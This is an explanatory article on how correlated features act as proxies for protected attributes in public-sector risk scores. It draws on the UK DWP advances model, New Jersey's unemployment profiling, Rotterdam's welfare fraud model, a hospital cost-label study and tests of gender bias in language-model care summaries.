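# Proxy variables in machine learning for public policy: when correlated features carry information a government may not use

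## Risk scores in government and the attributes they are not supposed to use

A risk score is a number that a public body assigns to a person, household or claim to express how likely an outcome is, such as fraud, long-term unemployment or harm to a child. Because staff are limited, governments use these scores to decide whose tax returns to audit first, which benefit claims to check and which jobseekers to call in for help. The scores may come from machine learning or much older statistical methods. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) classifies both, along with decision trees, as automated decision-making tools.

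Law or ethics bars agencies from basing these decisions on certain characteristics, such as race, sex and religion, which are called protected attributes. Agencies usually exclude them from the data used to produce a score. But much of the remaining data, such as a person's address or occupation, correlates with protected attributes, so scores can still differ by race or sex even when the data includes neither. Each piece of information about a person that a model takes as input is called a feature, and a feature that stands in for a protected attribute is a proxy variable.

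Government departments in the United Kingdom were using or testing several scoring and flagging systems in 2026. A Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) picks out migrants and recommends immigration decisions or enforcement action, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, describes another Home Office tool, which marks possible "sham" marriages with a red or green light. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's welfare benefits, is testing a model to help select Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people on low incomes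 or out of work.

### From past records to a decision

Government risk scores are built from administrative data, the records that public bodies collect while running programmes, such as benefit claims, tax returns and court files. These records suit prediction well because they cover everyone in a programme, while a survey covers only the people who agreed to answer. They also go back years, and agencies can use identity numbers to link their files to one another's. The same file often contains both the application and its outcome, because the office that took the application later recorded what happened to it.

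Officials find overpayments only in the claims they check, so recorded outcomes partly reflect where they chose to look. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. If the police watch it more closely than other neighbourhoods, they will register more crime there.

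A DWP model in service since about 2022 shows how an agency uses such records to make decisions. People who have just claimed Universal Credit can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, and it scores requests for fraud risk before paying. Much of what the public knows about the scoring comes from DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

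To build the score, analysts start with past requests. For each one, they record features, which in this case describe the claim (DWP withholds the details), and a label, which is the outcome the model is to predict. DWP takes its label from what happened to earlier advances. Some labels are easy to choose, since people broadly agree on which emails are spam, for example. But an employer who wants to predict "good" employees must first decide what good means. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if it means never arriving late, the label will count against people who can only afford to live far from work.

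A training algorithm then searches for the weights that best reproduce the labels from the features. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, the result is a formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are a person's features, b₁ to bₖ are the weights, b₀ is a constant and p is the estimated probability of the outcome. If a weight is positive, a higher value of its feature raises the score. DWP discloses only that its model is a supervised binary classifier, which is trained on labelled examples to sort cases into two classes. Its output is also a probability, in this case that the advance is fraudulent.

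The model scores each new request using live claim data. Requests above a threshold go to a member of staff, as the barristers' magazine Counsel explains. The threshold is a policy choice, because a lower one catches more fraud but also delays more honest claimants. The employee reviews the evidence and approves or declines the advance. DWP does not tell the employee the risk rating or that a model picked the request, and it mixes in requests from a randomly chosen control group to guard against reviewer bias.

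DWP also uses the control group to measure the model's performance, and estimates that the model is around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. If random selection has a low hit rate, most of the requests the model flags can still be honest. The direct yield looks modest. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP put it at around 7,000 declined requests and less than £5 million over three years, but argued that its controls as a whole had prevented far more. In October 2026 the department also told Parliament that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is consistent with the advances model only if a check by staff before payment does not count as an investigation.

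DWP calls the human decision its ultimate safeguard. The value of such a safeguard probably depends on how the office organizes the work. Privacy International found that Home Office officials must explain why they reject an IPIC recommendation but not why they accept one, which makes accepting easier. Child welfare workers seem less inclined to defer to the model. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. In both settings the review comes late in the process, so an official can clear a claimant whom the model flagged, but only after the model has determined who comes under scrutiny.

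### Which attributes are off limits

Protected attributes vary between countries and between statutes. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination covers many of the same attributes. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD* (2025), it also covers the source of a person's lawful income, which the British Act leaves out.

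Even a fixed list of protected characteristics can be open to dispute. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), treats nationality as unprotected, on the ground that the Equality Act refers to it without making it a protected characteristic. That reading is doubtful, since section 9 of the Act defines race, which is a protected characteristic, to include nationality.

Many people also think that a state should not hold certain other attributes against anyone, whether or not the law allows it. One is poverty, since a score that rises as income falls sends inspectors to the households least able to cope with a delayed payment. Another is past receipt of benefits. Scoring it penalises people for having used an entitlement, and public files hold far more about families who relied on the state than about families who paid for private help. A parent's own childhood contact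 with social services can also enter a child welfare score, although the parent had no say in it. Health overlaps with disability, but DWP notes that an illness a claimant reports may not meet the Act's definition. IPIC takes in data on health and vulnerabilities, as well as GPS tracking data on people on immigration bail.

Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that differentiation of this kind can be unfair, for instance where it reinforces social inequality, and still fall outside non-discrimination statutes, most of which apply only to protected characteristics. The strength of this objection depends largely on what a high score leads to. Officials who want to offer help to poor or sick people have to know who is poor or sick, and an illness may be the best reason to release someone from detention.

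### New Jersey's rule on profiling the unemployed

Under New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Worker profiling system; notice to applicant of benefits, services available* (2023), the state profiles new claimants of unemployment benefit to find those likely to use up their full entitlement. It refers claimants with high scores to reemployment services, which the legislature considered them to need most.

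The New Jersey Administrative Code's regulation *Statistical modeling process* describes how the state labour department estimates each claimant's probability of exhausting benefits. The department uses a statistical model with coefficients, or weights, on "nondiscriminatory variables". These must include industry, occupation or both. They may include education, job tenure and the local unemployment rate, and the department may add others. It ranks claimants by their scores every day. The profiling system may not use age, race or ethnic group, gender, colour, national origin, disability, religion, political affiliation or citizenship.

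The list includes political affiliation, which the British Act does not list, and citizenship, which DWP's reading of that Act would leave unprotected. The restrictions all concern inputs. The department complies by keeping nine columns out of the model, and the section does not require it to compare the scores of men and women, or of Black and white claimants. The permitted variables may not be neutral either. Men and women cluster in different occupations, a 22-year-old cannot have twenty years of job tenure, and the local unemployment rate carries some information about race where housing is segregated. IZA World of Labor, a series of research summaries for policymakers, cautions that profiling can misclassify many jobseekers, and that it can either reinforce existing patterns of discrimination or prevent them.

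### Unawareness and the two kinds of discrimination

New Jersey's approach, known technically as unawareness or blindness, is to leave the protected attribute out of a model's inputs and do nothing more. It is appealing because an outsider can check it by reading a list of variables, and because it answers the most obvious complaint, that the model uses the attribute directly.

Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in the United States) means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A model that added points to a person's risk score for belonging to a particular ethnic group would be a clear case. According to Privacy International, the UK Home Office agreed in 2020, under threat of litigation, to withdraw a tool for sorting visa applications that discriminated between certain nationalities.

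Unawareness gives much less protection against indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States. This occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intends the result. Under the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Disparate Impact Discrimination Rule Notice of Proposal* (2024), a practice with such an effect is lawful only if it is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" and no equally effective alternative would discriminate less. Courts and legislatures differ on the exact test. In *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, the legal charity Public Law Project argues that the British marriage tool's outputs appear to discriminate indirectly on the basis of nationality.

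### Counting wrongful flags

Showing that a score disadvantages a group requires measurement, and the conclusion can depend on which measure is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency scores two groups of 1,000 claimants each for the risk that their claims are incorrect. 10% of the claims in group A are incorrect and 40% in group B. These percentages are the groups' base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome.

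| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 100 | 400 |
| Correct claims | 900 | 600 |
| Incorrect claims that the model flags | 60 | 210 |
| Correct claims that the model flags | 90 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 90 of 900 = 10% | 90 of 600 = 15% |
| False discovery rate | 90 of 150 = 60% | 90 of 300 = 30% |
| False positive share | 90 of 1,000 = 9% | 90 of 1,000 = 9% |

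The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. By this measure group B fares worse, because an honest member of B has a 15% risk of a needless check, compared with 10% in group A. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged by mistake. By this measure group A fares worse, since 60% of its flags are wrong. The false positive share is the number of wrongful flags divided by the number of people in the group, and it is the same for both groups.

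DWP reports the share of advance requests that its model flags and the share of flagged requests that staff decline. If a refusal counts as proof that the flag was right, the second figure is one minus the false discovery rate. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff declined the flagged requests at equivalent rates. The share of all requests flagged wrongly is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so a larger proportion of non-UK nationals must have gone through a check that ended in approval. For some age groups, DWP found both more flags and a lower chance that a flag was correct.

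The department believes that fraudsters misstate their circumstances, so a false request may resemble honest ones from a particular group. It judged the concerns about discrimination minimal, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. The IMA, which monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into possible discrimination against certain nationalities in advance claims and closed the matter without further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

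The false positive rate is harder to obtain than the other two measures because it requires knowing how many unflagged people were honest. An agency can learn this only by checking some of them, e.g. through a random control group. Where a high score brings help, as in New Jersey, the more serious mistake is usually a false negative, in which the model gives too low a score to someone who needed the service.

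### What "proxy" can mean

Writers on this subject use "proxy" in three senses and do not always signal which one they have in mind.

A label can be a proxy for a policy's goal. DWP wants to find fraud, but it counts a flag as correct when a member of staff refuses the request. If staff refused honest requests from one group more readily than from others, DWP would count those refusals as successes, and a model retrained on them would flag more people from that group.

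When an attribute is not recorded, analysts sometimes use an estimate as a proxy, such as inferring ethnicity from surnames and addresses to compare groups. Missing data of this kind also complicated the study of a Dutch score for inspecting student grants. Universal Credit claimants may skip the equality questions, and too few of those the model flagged had answered them to allow a comparison. DWP therefore measured age, which it could calculate from dates of birth, and reported that it could identify "no direct proxies" for the other protected characteristics.

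Finally, a feature can be a proxy for a protected attribute, as occupation may be for sex in the New Jersey model. This is what "proxy" means in "proxy variable" and "proxy discrimination". Accounts differ on what makes a feature a proxy. Some require only that the attribute can be guessed from the feature. Others also require that the model's output depend on the feature, or that the feature get its predictive weight from the attribute the agency left out.

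## How a model learns an attribute that was removed from its data

If a protected attribute helps predict an outcome and an agency removes it from a model's inputs, features that correlate with the attribute take on part of its weight. Economists call this omitted-variable bias, and for simple models they can calculate its size exactly.

### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose that an outcome Y depends on a feature X and a protected attribute S as follows:

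Y = a + bX + cS

The constant is a. The weight b is the difference in Y that goes with a one-unit difference in X among people with the same S, and c is the difference that goes with S among people with the same X. (Real data also contain random error, which does not alter the result.) Because X and S correlate, X partly predicts S:

S = s₀ + dX + v

Here s₀ is the average of S among people with X = 0, d is the difference in S associated with X, and v is the part of S that X cannot predict. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

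Y = (a + cs₀) + (b + cd)X + cv

If the agency drops S and fits the model on X alone, the last term becomes part of the random error and X receives the weight b + cd, where the extra cd is the proxy effect.

For example, let Y be the probability that a benefit claim contains an error, and let X be 1 for people who have recently moved house. Suppose that

Y = 0.10 + 0.05X + 0.10S

Half the claimants have S = 1. So do 80% of those who moved and 20% of those who did not, which makes d equal to 0.60. Without S, the weight on moving house rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.11, and the constant rises from 0.10 to 0.12. For 1,000 claimants, the results are:

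| | Claimants | Actual risk | Score without S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved, S = 1 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Moved, S = 0 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Did not move, S = 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Did not move, S = 0 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.208 for people with S = 1 and 0.142 for people with S = 0, although the model never had access to S. If S were an input, the averages would be 0.24 and 0.11, so removing S closes only about half of the gap. Of the remaining 0.066, 0.030 would exist even if moving house kept its original weight, because people with S = 1 move more often. The proxy effect adds the other 0.036.

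The model makes its largest errors on people who do not fit the usual pattern. The 100 claimants who moved but have S = 0 have a risk of 0.15 but get a score of 0.23, because most people who moved are in the other group. Statistical corrections can bring the weight on moving house back to 0.05, usually by using S during training.

A proxy effect requires both c and d to differ from zero. A feature that closely tracks sex gets no extra weight if sex does not help predict the outcome once the other features are in the model. A feature with no predictive value of its own can still get a substantial weight. If b were zero in the example, moving house would get a weight of 0.06, all of it from S. The effect can also be negative, so that removing the attribute lowers the feature's weight.

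*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) uses the term "proxy effects" and tests a method of eliminating them on data from the US programme for profiling unemployed workers. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied the same reasoning to bail. In their hypothetical example of 100 defendants, half of them Black and half white, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white ones have a criminal record. A record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted probability of missing a court date in a regression that includes race, and 70.7 points in one that leaves race out.

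The race-blind version predicts an average risk of 0.67 for Black defendants and 0.32 for white defendants, a gap of 0.35. If a record had kept its original weight, the gap would have been 0.27. Most of the disparity in this example therefore comes from the difference in criminal records, and a correction aimed only at the proxy effect would not remove that part.

Yang and Dobbie point out that the formula is a mechanical link between two regressions, one with the attribute and one without. It therefore holds whether or not the weights describe causes, but it is exact only for linear models. In a logistic regression or a set of decision trees, the amounts differ, but training still favours any combination of features that helps reproduce the labels, including one that helps because it reveals S.

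### Redundant encoding

Real files contain far more than one correlated feature. Computer scientists use the term redundant encoding when the remaining columns also contain the information in a deleted column. Sometimes a single feature is enough to reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a name on a CV, which often reveals gender. In a browsing history, by contrast, the information is spread over many visits, each of which reveals little.

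Many features that are each weakly correlated with S can together predict it accurately. Suppose each feature is present in 60% of people with S = 1 and 40% of people with S = 0, the two groups are the same size, and the features are unrelated to one another within each group. A guess based on one feature will be right 60% of the time. A majority vote of 5 features will be right 68% of the time, of 25 features about 85%, and of 101 features about 98%. Features in real data overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly. Still, an agency that screened its columns one at a time and rejected only those strongly correlated with S would keep every feature in this example.

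Linking records makes it easier for a model to recover a removed attribute, partly because linked files have more columns. When a benefit file is joined to housing, tax and education files, analysts can also compute new columns, such as a mother's age when her first child was born.

More flexible models can also infer S from combinations of features. Suppose people with S = 1 in a city mostly live in flats in the north and in houses in the south, while everyone else does the opposite. If the numbers balance, neither district nor housing type predicts S on its own. A regression with one weight per feature can only add the two together, so it misses the pattern. A decision tree can split on district and then on housing type, which separates the groups almost completely. It will do so only if the distinction improves its predictions of the label, since ordinary training does not aim to predict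 S itself.

Deleting the best proxy may achieve little, because a model trained without it shifts some of its weight to the next best proxy, just as weight shifted to the first proxy when the attribute was removed. *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) reports that machine learning researchers widely regard unawareness, the practice of withholding the attribute from the model, as naive for this reason, even when developers also remove close proxies.

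### Why features correlate with protected attributes

The formula takes d as given, whatever produced the correlation. But the cause of the correlation affects what a proxy effect means and whether an agency can change the correlation itself.

Sometimes the removed attribute affects a feature that stays in the data. Women take more time out of work than men to care for children, so gaps in an employment record carry information about sex. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, 2023) explains that Dutch welfare recipients must reach a certain level of Dutch or risk a cut in their benefits, and that anyone with eight years of schooling in Dutch passes automatically. The number of days a person has spent under this requirement is therefore relevant mainly to people who went to school abroad.

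Sometimes a removed attribute and a feature left in the data have a common cause. A family's origins influence both a child's first name and the religion the child grows up in, so a name can reveal religion even though neither caused the other.

Common causes also make c harder to interpret. The commission that built Virginia's risk tool for sentencing found race highly predictive of reoffending but left it out. According to Yang and Dobbie, it believed that race was "standing in" for circumstances that are hard to measure, such as economic deprivation, poor schools and limited job opportunities. If the commission was right, the weight that a feature such as employment status takes over from race may reflect deprivation, which could be relevant to the prediction. The formula cannot separate this from information about race itself, because it has no term for unrecorded circumstances.

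The state's own conduct can also create a correlation, as when police record more crime in the neighbourhoods they watch most closely. All eight criminal justice tools in Yang and Dobbie's survey leave out race but use some measure of past crime. The Dutch police tested a crime prediction system that used the percentage of residents with a non-Western migration background, then dropped that variable before the national rollout in 2017. The system still uses past reports to make predictions, and van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes consider those reports heavily influenced by human bias (*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, 2025).

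Benefit inspections can create a similar correlation. Dutch authorities used to run projects that searched for benefit fraud in selected neighbourhoods, and one data protection officer warned that the projects would confirm the assumptions about poor areas on which they were based. "We will find fraud here because we have looked," the officer wrote, in a document quoted by Lighthouse Reports (2024). The government announced in November 2023 that it would stop these projects. The results of past tax audits present the same problem. An agency can do little about the link between names and religion, but it can weaken a correlation created by its own selection of cases if it chooses some of them at random.

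### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients. Some had to show bank statements, while others had inspectors in their homes who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Braun and colleagues, who are journalists, obtained the model and its code through freedom of information requests. The city also accidentally gave them training data in the source code of some charts.

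The model had 315 inputs. They included age, sex, neighbourhood, number of children, the length of the person's current relationship in days, hobbies, psychological problems and missed appointments. Caseworkers supplied judgements of a recipient's perseverance, ability to cope with setbacks and physical appearance. The inputs did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, according to a version of the investigation republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. More than half of the city's residents are first- or second-generation migrants.

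About 20 of the model's inputs concerned language, and one of these had codes for 265 languages. Braun and colleagues considered the language variables the model's strongest proxy for ethnicity. To measure their combined effect, they made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch, and scored both. People were about 2.2 times as likely to cross the high-risk threshold in the poor-Dutch copy.

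Other variables also carried this information. Several variables about contacts and meetings with the city showed whether a person had completed the language requirement. Caseworkers also recorded how long they expected a person to take to find a job, and they tended to give longer estimates for people who had not passed the requirement. They were less likely to enter a comment on "attitude" for people with weak Dutch, so even an empty field carried some information about language. The model could combine these clues because it consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions and each correcting errors left by the ones before it.

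A model can still learn information about sex after sex is removed from its inputs if related inputs remain. Van Schie and colleagues analysed a letter from the city alderman responsible for welfare that ranks the model's inputs by importance, on a scale where age, the most important, scores 100. Being a woman scores 9.90, age at first childbirth 11.17, and number of children 10.85. The city calculated age at first childbirth by subtracting the age of a mother's oldest child from her own. The letter marks sex as removed in 2021, but not age at first childbirth or number of children.

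The letter also marks several language variables as removed that year. Rotterdam's director of income later acknowledged that the city had tried to remove proxies for ethnicity after an external audit, but that some had remained. The city changed its selection of variables four times, then suspended the model after finding bias it could not eliminate.

The investigation leaves some uncertainty about the proxies' effects. Language is an imperfect guide to origin, as some people born in the Netherlands also have low literacy, and Turkish speakers were underrepresented among the high scores. Features could also counteract one another. When the journalists changed only a person's sex, women scored almost 0.02 higher than men, but the average difference in the unaltered data was about 0.01, so other characteristics that correlate with sex must have partly offset its effect. Because the city withheld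 the outcomes of past investigations, Braun and colleagues could not check whether groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often.

The way the training cases were selected gives further reason for doubt. Some came from random checks, others from anonymous tips or investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had a record of some violation, compared with around 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Age was still the most important input, and younger people received higher scores.

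This kind of selection can create an association in the data that does not exist in the population. Braun and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations, and women more often come to the city's attention through tips. A model trained on the results would associate women with fraud, even if women and men broke the rules equally often.

### When the label is wrong

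Errors in a label can produce a proxy effect even when the attribute has no connection with the outcome that the agency cares about. In the earlier example, suppose that the true probability of an error in a claim is 0.10 + 0.05X, so that S is irrelevant. Inspectors, however, examine claims from people with S = 1 more harshly and record errors in an additional 10% of them. The recorded outcome is then

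Y = 0.10 + 0.05X + 0.10S

The equation is the same as before, so a model trained without S will again give moving house a weight of 0.11. The additional 0.06 now reflects only the inspectors' behaviour. As with the refusals that DWP counts as correct flags, an accuracy check based on these labels would not reveal the problem, and the weight of 0.11 would score better than the correct weight of 0.05.

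The best-known study of a mismeasured label is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. They examined a commercial product that American hospitals and insurers use to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Government agencies build and use similar tools, according to the study.

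The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. If a patient's risk was above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified them for the programme. If it was above the 55th, the hospital referred them to their doctor for consideration. The inputs were age, sex and a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, which the developers used as a stand-in for health needs.

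The score predicted cost almost identically for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

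The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, for a given number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and inflexible jobs, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce this gap in spending. The researchers did not determine which inputs were responsible, but claims data record what care people received, so past spending and patterns of treatment probably accounted for much of the difference in predicted costs.

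To estimate the effect on access to the programme, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of inputs, again without race, and changed only the label. The three labels were total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic conditions. The results below cover patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

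| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those selected. It also found people with more chronic conditions but missed some of the most expensive patients. None of the three models used race as an input, so the differences come from the label each was trained to predict.

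Doctors corrected the original scores only slightly. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment at each level of risk had been random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where, by one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

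This is a strong reason to examine the label before the features. Not every agency can repair its label as easily as the hospital, which had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with cost. A fraud department's only record of which claims were honest comes from its own inspectors.

Proxies and faulty labels seem to do the most damage together. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into seven datasets on subjects such as income, reoffending, credit and medical images. They changed some favourable labels to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group, strengthened or weakened the proxies, and removed some of the group's members from the training data. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Combinations of proxies and biased labels could be far more harmful than underrepresentation of the group in the training data, which many earlier studies had treated as a main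 cause of discrimination. The omitted-variable formula suggests a reason. The proxy effect is the group's effect on the label (c) multiplied by how strongly the features predict group membership (d), so a labelling error that raises c does more harm when d is larger.

### Case notes and language models

Much of what public bodies know about people is in free text, such as a social worker's account of a home visit. Deleting a column for sex leaves the pronouns in these notes, and deleting the pronouns would still leave clues such as a mention of a husband or an army career. Care services in the United Kingdom and the United States have begun to use large language models to write and summarise such records.

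Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether language models' summaries of people's care needs depend on gender. The study took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London local authority and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. Four models summarised both versions. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 were from 2024, and the other two were from 2019. Since each pair described identical needs, any systematic difference between the summaries had to come from the models.

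Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Gemma used more words about physical and mental health for men, and described their needs more directly. Its summaries used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times against 276, and "complex" 167 times against 105. In one pair of summaries, the man had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Invented diagnoses were extremely rare, so the differences arose mainly because Gemma left out details about women.

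If care managers allocate services based on such summaries, women could receive less help than men with the same needs, although Rickman did not measure their decisions. A summary can also become an input to another model. Removing "Mr" and "Mrs" from it first would not remove all information about sex, because the choice between "complex medical history" and "medical history" would still carry some.

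In Rickman's test, the notes stated the person's gender outright. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) studied how models use the surrounding details in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*. They used French patient records to examine how language models connect gender with other social determinants of health, the personal and social circumstances that affect a patient's health. They found that the models relied on stereotypes about these circumstances when making decisions that involved gender.

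A language model contains associations from its earlier training text, a source of correlation that Rotterdam's model did not have. These associations may not hold among an agency's clients, and no analysis of the agency's data will reveal them. A model trained only on the agency's files can learn only the associations in those files, where analysts can look for them.

It is unclear how common the problem is in current systems. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, found gender bias in 15 of the 16 studies that tested for it, but many of those studies used models as old as BERT and GPT-3.5. The models Rickman tested were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and the texts were no longer than 500 words, much shorter than a full care file. Newer and larger models may do better or worse. Gemma and Llama 3 produced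 different results despite being similar in size and age, which suggests that an agency would have to test the particular model it plans to use. Rickman has published the code for doing so.

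## What makes one feature a proxy for another

DWP reported that it could identify "no direct proxies" for protected characteristics other than age in its advances model. Whether that is plausible depends on the definition of a proxy. A file on benefit claimants probably contains dozens if any correlated feature counts, but it may contain none if a feature counts only when officials chose it to select people by race or sex.

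Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys existing definitions and finds that some rely on statistical dependence, others on causal effects or intentions. Everyday phrases also describe different relationships. "Postcode is a proxy for race" describes a correlation between two facts about people, while "the model uses postcode as a proxy for race" describes what a model does with one of them. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson calls the question of which relationship matters the "hard proxy problem", as opposed to the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a model. In a draft paper, *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Hellman (2025) adopts the term and argues that the usual answers cannot settle the question.

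Let P be the suspected proxy, S the protected attribute and Y the outcome that a model predicts.

### Correlation

On the simplest account, one feature, P, is a proxy for another, S, if the two correlate. The writer Cathy O'Neil seems to use the term this way when she calls zip code a proxy for race "in our segregated society", in an interview that Tschantz quotes. An analyst with data on both P and S can apply this account without a theory of causes or motives. It also covers any single feature from which a model could recover S, whatever the model's designers intended.

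However, the size of a correlation depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool with a feature that correlates strongly with S in the United States and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia or in the world as a whole. The vendor markets the tool worldwide, but most of its users are in Atlanta. It is unclear which of these correlations should determine whether the feature is a proxy for S. How much a feature reveals also depends on what other features are known. For example, the language someone speaks at home is much better evidence that they are an immigrant once the country they live in is known.

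The account is also very broad, since almost any interesting feature correlates at least weakly with race. Requiring a minimum strength of correlation would exclude some features, but not always the right ones. Suppose a clinic tests patients for the gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia and uses the result to predict who will develop the disease. The variant is more common in some racial groups, so the test result counts as a proxy for race. Tschantz says this seems odd because the result has far more to do with the disease than with race.

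*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses a stricter form of correlation, in which a feature P must predict the protected attribute S and S must also predict P. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the room a person uses meets this condition. Their locker number does not, because it reveals their sex but their sex does not reveal the locker number. A model could still use the locker number to work out the room, and the room would then be the proxy. The test would tend to exclude attendance at a women's college, since almost every graduate is a woman but most women studied elsewhere.

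*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) still requires correlation, but also requires that the model's predictions depend on P. Analysts can measure both conditions, but the sickle cell test would also meet them.

### Predictive power that comes from the protected attribute

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and whose usefulness to the decision-maker comes "at least in part" from that disproportionate effect.

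Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose model charges members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership presumably predicts claims because members are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers. If the model also had each customer's genetic predisposition, membership would probably no longer help predict claims. Prince and Schwarcz therefore consider membership a proxy for genetic information.

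They do not consider it a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more. Membership would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race, if recorded factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. The account can therefore distinguish between two correlations of the same feature, which a correlation test alone cannot. It also gives a sensible result for the sickle cell test, which would be just as predictive if race were in the model.

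In the omitted-variable formula, P has the weight b + cd when S is missing and b when S is included. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as saying that P is a proxy only if controlling for S would remove all of P's predictive power, so that b is zero. Hellman objects with the example of a bank whose model, trained without data on race, uses zip code to predict repayment and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Because zip code also correlates with wealth and income, it would still predict repayment among people of the same race. Zip code is therefore not a proxy for race on this strict reading, although the result resembles redlining, the old practice of refusing to serve predominantly Black areas.

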